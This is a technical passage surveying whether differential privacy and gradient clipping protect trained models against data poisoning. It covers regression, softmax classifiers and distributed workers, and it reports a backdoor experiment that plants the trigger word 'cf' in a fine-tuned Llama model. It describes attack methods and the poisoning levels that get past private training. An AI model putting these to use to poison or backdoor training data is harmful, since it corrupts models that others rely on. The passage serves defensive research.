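Suppose that training on clean data produces a dangerously wrong model once in a million runs, and that ε_DP = 1 and δ = 0. Five poisoned records can raise this probability to at most 0.015%, and ten to at most 2.2%. With 14 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If δ is instead 10⁻⁹, the bound's δ term alone exceeds 100% with 22 or more poisoned records, however rare failures are on clean data.

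This bound is the same whether the attacker changes labels, covariates or both. It gives robustness to a fixed fraction of false records if the algorithm almost never fails on clean data. An algorithm that fails with probability e^(−2kε_DP) on clean data fails with probability at most e^(−kε_DP) after k records change. If 1% of 100 million records are false and ε_DP = 1, the failure probability on clean data would have to be e^(−2,000,000). Pure privacy can give such a guarantee, but approximate privacy with an ordinary δ cannot.

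### Private regression with false covariates

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave an efficient private regression algorithm that clips residuals and covariates separately, but it handles only false labels. They knew of no efficient private algorithm that was also robust when both the covariates and the labels of some examples are replaced. The only known method took exponential time, although it needed just d/α² + d/(αε_DP) samples for an error of ασ.

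Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, closed much of this gap. They assume Gaussian covariates with an unknown covariance matrix and Gaussian noise, and let the attacker replace a fraction ε of the points. For any α of at least order ε log(1/ε), their algorithm reaches a covariance-weighted error of ασ in polynomial time with pure differential privacy. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

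d²/α² + d/(αε_DP) + d log(R√L)/ε_DP

samples, where R bounds the length of w* and L bounds the variance of the covariates in any direction (on a scale where σ = 1). With approximate privacy, log(1/δ)/ε_DP replaces the last term. No efficient algorithm for regression under pure differential privacy had existed before, even for clean data.

The method starts from the exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy. Each candidate w receives a score s(w), which is roughly the number of records that would have to change before a robust regression accepted w. The algorithm then draws w with probability proportional to exp(−ε_DP s(w)/2). Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so the exponential and the normalising constant each change by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP/2), which gives pure differential privacy. An attacker who replaces εn records can move each score by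 at most εn, however long or well aligned the false covariates are.

Computing such a score exactly would mean searching over subsets of the data. Anderson and colleagues replace the search with a sum-of-squares relaxation, a convex program built from polynomial constraints. To reach the best error rate, the program must use the resilience of Gaussian data, which earlier researchers had suspected was impossible. They show that applying resilience to the subsets of samples that the program selects is enough. They also avoid publishing an estimate of the covariance matrix, because doing so would have raised the privacy term from d/(αε_DP) to d²/(αε_DP).

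In the running example, the smallest α is about 0.046, ignoring constants. For ε_DP = 1, the first term is about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples and the second is about 200,000. Privacy therefore adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed to handle false covariates with an unknown covariance. The exponential-time method would need about 5 million samples, and so would the algorithm of Liu and colleagues for false labels when κ is moderate.

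The d² factor is probably unavoidable for efficient algorithms. A private algorithm with a small enough failure probability is automatically robust, so the statistical-query lower bound for robust regression with unknown covariance applies to it. The 2025 result therefore settles the sample size that efficient methods need for Gaussian data, subject to the usual limits of statistical-query bounds.

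The theorem leaves open whether there is a practical method. Sum-of-squares programs are usually far too slow for thousands of covariates, and the theorem does not cover heavier tails. The private and robust mean gradient that Liu and colleagues suggested would keep the speed of gradient descent, but Anderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether filters can be made private.

### The output layer of a neural network

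A network that sorts inputs into K classes first turns each input into a feature vector h. Its last layer has a weight vector w_k for every class and converts the scores w_k·h into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(w_k·h) / (sum over j of exp(w_j·h)).

Training minimises −log p_y, where y is the label. Differentiating with respect to w_k gives

(p_k − t_k) h,

where t_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. This is again a prediction error times a vector of features.

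Each error p_k − t_k lies between −1 and 1, and the K errors form a vector of length at most √2, reached when the network is certain of one class and the label names another. Softmax therefore in effect clips the residual, and a false label can never produce a gradient longer than √2‖h‖. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the slightly looser bound 2‖h‖. In linear regression, by contrast, a label of one million produces a residual of about one million.

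An attacker who controls the inputs also controls h, directly in a one-layer classifier and through the earlier layers in a deeper network. The attacker can try to make many gradients parallel so that they add up even after clipping limits their length, as in the attack that produces a bias of order √d.

The analogy with linear regression is weaker for false labels. The regression proofs rely on covariates that average to zero, but many networks use ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. If each feature is a standard normal value with negatives set to zero, the average of many feature vectors is about 56% as long as a typical one. An attacker who relabels all of those examples in the same way produces gradients that point in largely the same direction, without changing any inputs.

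The features h also change during training, because the earlier layers learn from the same labels. False labels therefore gradually alter h, so there is no fixed set of honest covariates to which a resilience bound could apply. The loss is not convex either, so the network has no single w* from which to measure the error. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that an attacker who knows everything about the training can, by flipping labels alone, do damage that researchers had thought required sending false gradients.

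### Random label errors

Mislabelled points still have a lot of influence even when the error is bounded. Menon and three co-authors prove that when a linear classifier is trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to using a Huber-type loss, as it is in regression. They then construct data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and show that if every label has the same chance of being flipped, the classifier that minimizes the clipped loss does no better than guessing.

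The result holds even if the clip applies only to the error factor, not the features. The construction uses carefully placed points, so it does not contradict the guarantees for clipped regression, which assume evenly spread covariates. Menon and co-authors expect real data to be more benign.

Their remedy caps the gradient with respect to p, the predicted probability of the given label. This gradient has size 1/p, and they cap it at a threshold τ. They then multiply by the derivative of p with respect to the score, which is p(1 − p) for two classes. The table compares the size of the resulting gradient with respect to the score.

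| Probability of the given label | No clipping | Error clipped at 0.5 | 1/p clipped at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The variant gives almost no weight to the most suspicious labels, much as trimming does. But the network also learns slowly from correct labels to which it assigns low probability, so τ needs tuning.

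Menon and co-authors trained a 50-layer network on the image dataset CIFAR-10 after flipping labels at random. The table shows test accuracy.

| Training loss | No labels flipped | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 72.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Standard, gradient clipped | 88.3% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| Variant, τ = 2 | 91.6% | 88.6% | 83.6% | 72.2% |

Gradient clipping helped only slightly, and only at the highest noise level. But the experiment clipped the average gradient of each batch, while private training clips each example's gradient, so the result is only weak evidence about private training. The 2022 paper *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* instead caps the length of the vector of class scores, and reports that combining this with gradient clipping can further improve robustness.

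The variant also withstood some false inputs. In a one-dimensional test with 10,000 separable points and 50 outliers, the outliers moved the best parameter from infinity to zero under the standard and Huber-type losses, but barely changed it under the variant. Like other simulations with distant outliers, this test does not cover a cluster of false inputs of ordinary length in many dimensions.

### Poisoned workers

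In distributed training, many computers, called workers, hold separate parts of the data and send gradients to a central server. Robust aggregation protects the server against workers that send arbitrary messages. Peng and colleagues show that robust aggregation can do worse than simply averaging the gradients when the poisoned workers follow the protocol and only their labels are false.

Whether robust methods are more accurate than plain averaging depends on two distances. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that average. If a fraction ε of the workers are poisoned, plain averaging gives a squared gradient error of order ε²A². The error of robust methods depends on ξ but not on A, so they are more accurate when A is much larger than ξ, as it can be when a poisoned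 worker may send any gradient.

For softmax regression with non-negative features, false labels can raise A to at most 2√K times the length of the longest average feature vector among the workers. If each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has, ξ is of the same order. The table shows the errors in that case as multiples of ξ², omitting constants.

| Aggregation | Order of error | 10% of workers poisoned | 30% poisoned |
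|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | ε² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean of each coordinate | ε²/(1 − 2ε)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA, which drops the most distant messages | ε²/(1 − 3ε)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping, which shortens distant messages | ε | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Peng and colleagues prove that no method that treats workers alike can do better than order ε² here. Their proof for the trimmed mean contains a factor that can be as large as the number of honest workers, which the summary of the rates omits.

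A robust method fails in this setting because honest workers look like outliers. If only one worker has pictures of the digit 7, its gradient differs from all the others, and discarding that gradient removes the evidence about the digit. Trimming likewise removed the evidence about rare features in linear regression.

The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, on the MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The poisoned worker changed each label b either to 9 − b or to the class with the lowest probability under the current model. When each worker held data from only one class, all methods lost accuracy, but the plain average lost the least. When the data were spread evenly across workers, the plain average was clearly the worst method for softmax regression on MNIST.

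The plain average relies on uncorrupted features. If a poisoned worker could multiply its features by 1,000, the bound on A would rise 1,000-fold, while the guarantees for the robust methods would not change.

### False inputs and backdoors

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested both kinds of poisoning against the per-example clipping of DP-SGD. A linear classifier was trained to distinguish dresses from coats using 10,800 small images. The attacker added poisoned points equal to as much as 40% of that number. One attack flipped labels at random, while the other, by Steinhardt and colleagues, also chose the inputs. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy at 40% poisoning.

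| Attack | No clipping | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 2.8% | 1.1% (C = 4) |
| Chosen inputs and labels | 17.8% | 21.7% (C = 2) |

Larger clipping thresholds did not reduce the damage from the second attack, and adding noise did not help against either attack. Of the 4,320 false points in the second attack, 3,970 were copies of one coat image and the other 350 took two forms. Their gradients were therefore nearly parallel, as in the aligned attack on regression. Hong and colleagues regard such points as unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would find them. The attacker also optimised the second attack but chose the flipped labels at random, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of false inputs.

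Other experiments varied the number of false records. The attacker leaves each false record's label correct but alters its features to resemble those of a target the attacker wants the model to misclassify. On a dataset of customer purchases, lowering the clipping threshold C to 0.1 cut the success rate of attacks with a single false record from 47% to 9%. Attacks with several records succeeded at least 94% of the time at every threshold, although the average number of records needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced their success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

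A more recent experiment shows the same dependence on numbers in a language model. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. The attacker planted a backdoor by inserting the meaningless word "cf" into some texts and giving them a chosen label. The table shows how often the trained model assigned that label to new texts containing the word, averaged over five runs.

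| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε_DP = 8 | DP-SGD, ε_DP = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training reduced accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at ε_DP = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε_DP = 1. Waheed and colleagues attribute the loss of protection to the gradient direction that the poisoned texts share, which remains even when each text's influence is limited. They also relate the pattern to the way privacy guarantees weaken for groups. However, the formal guarantee is far weaker than the measured protection. At ε_DP = 8, the guarantee allows two poisoned texts to multiply the probability of failure by about 9 million, yet DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor from 67 poisoned texts.

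Noise offers little protection against a large group of poisoned examples because it averages out over many steps, while gradients that point the same way add up. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies models against attackers who alter both training data and test inputs. It uses batches of 128 images, C = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. If 1% of the images had parallel gradients at the cap, they would contribute 1.28 per batch on average, less than the noise. Over one pass through 50,000 images, they would contribute a total of 500, while the noise would add up to only about 59.

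Cleaning the inputs worked better against the backdoor in the language model. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, which deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context, both before training and when the classifier is in use. It kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every level of poisoning and lowered accuracy by about two points. The trigger, "cf", was easy to detect because it doesn't belong in a film review, and ONION removed it from every text. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to find.

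Earlier studies disagree about whether private training protects against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues cite one in which private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records. Another found a benefit at values of ε_DP too large to certify any protection, and attributed it to clipping alone. Both studies used convex models or small networks. The backdoor experiment used a much larger model, but its attacker always changed the text and the label together, so it does not separate the effect of false inputs from that of false labels.
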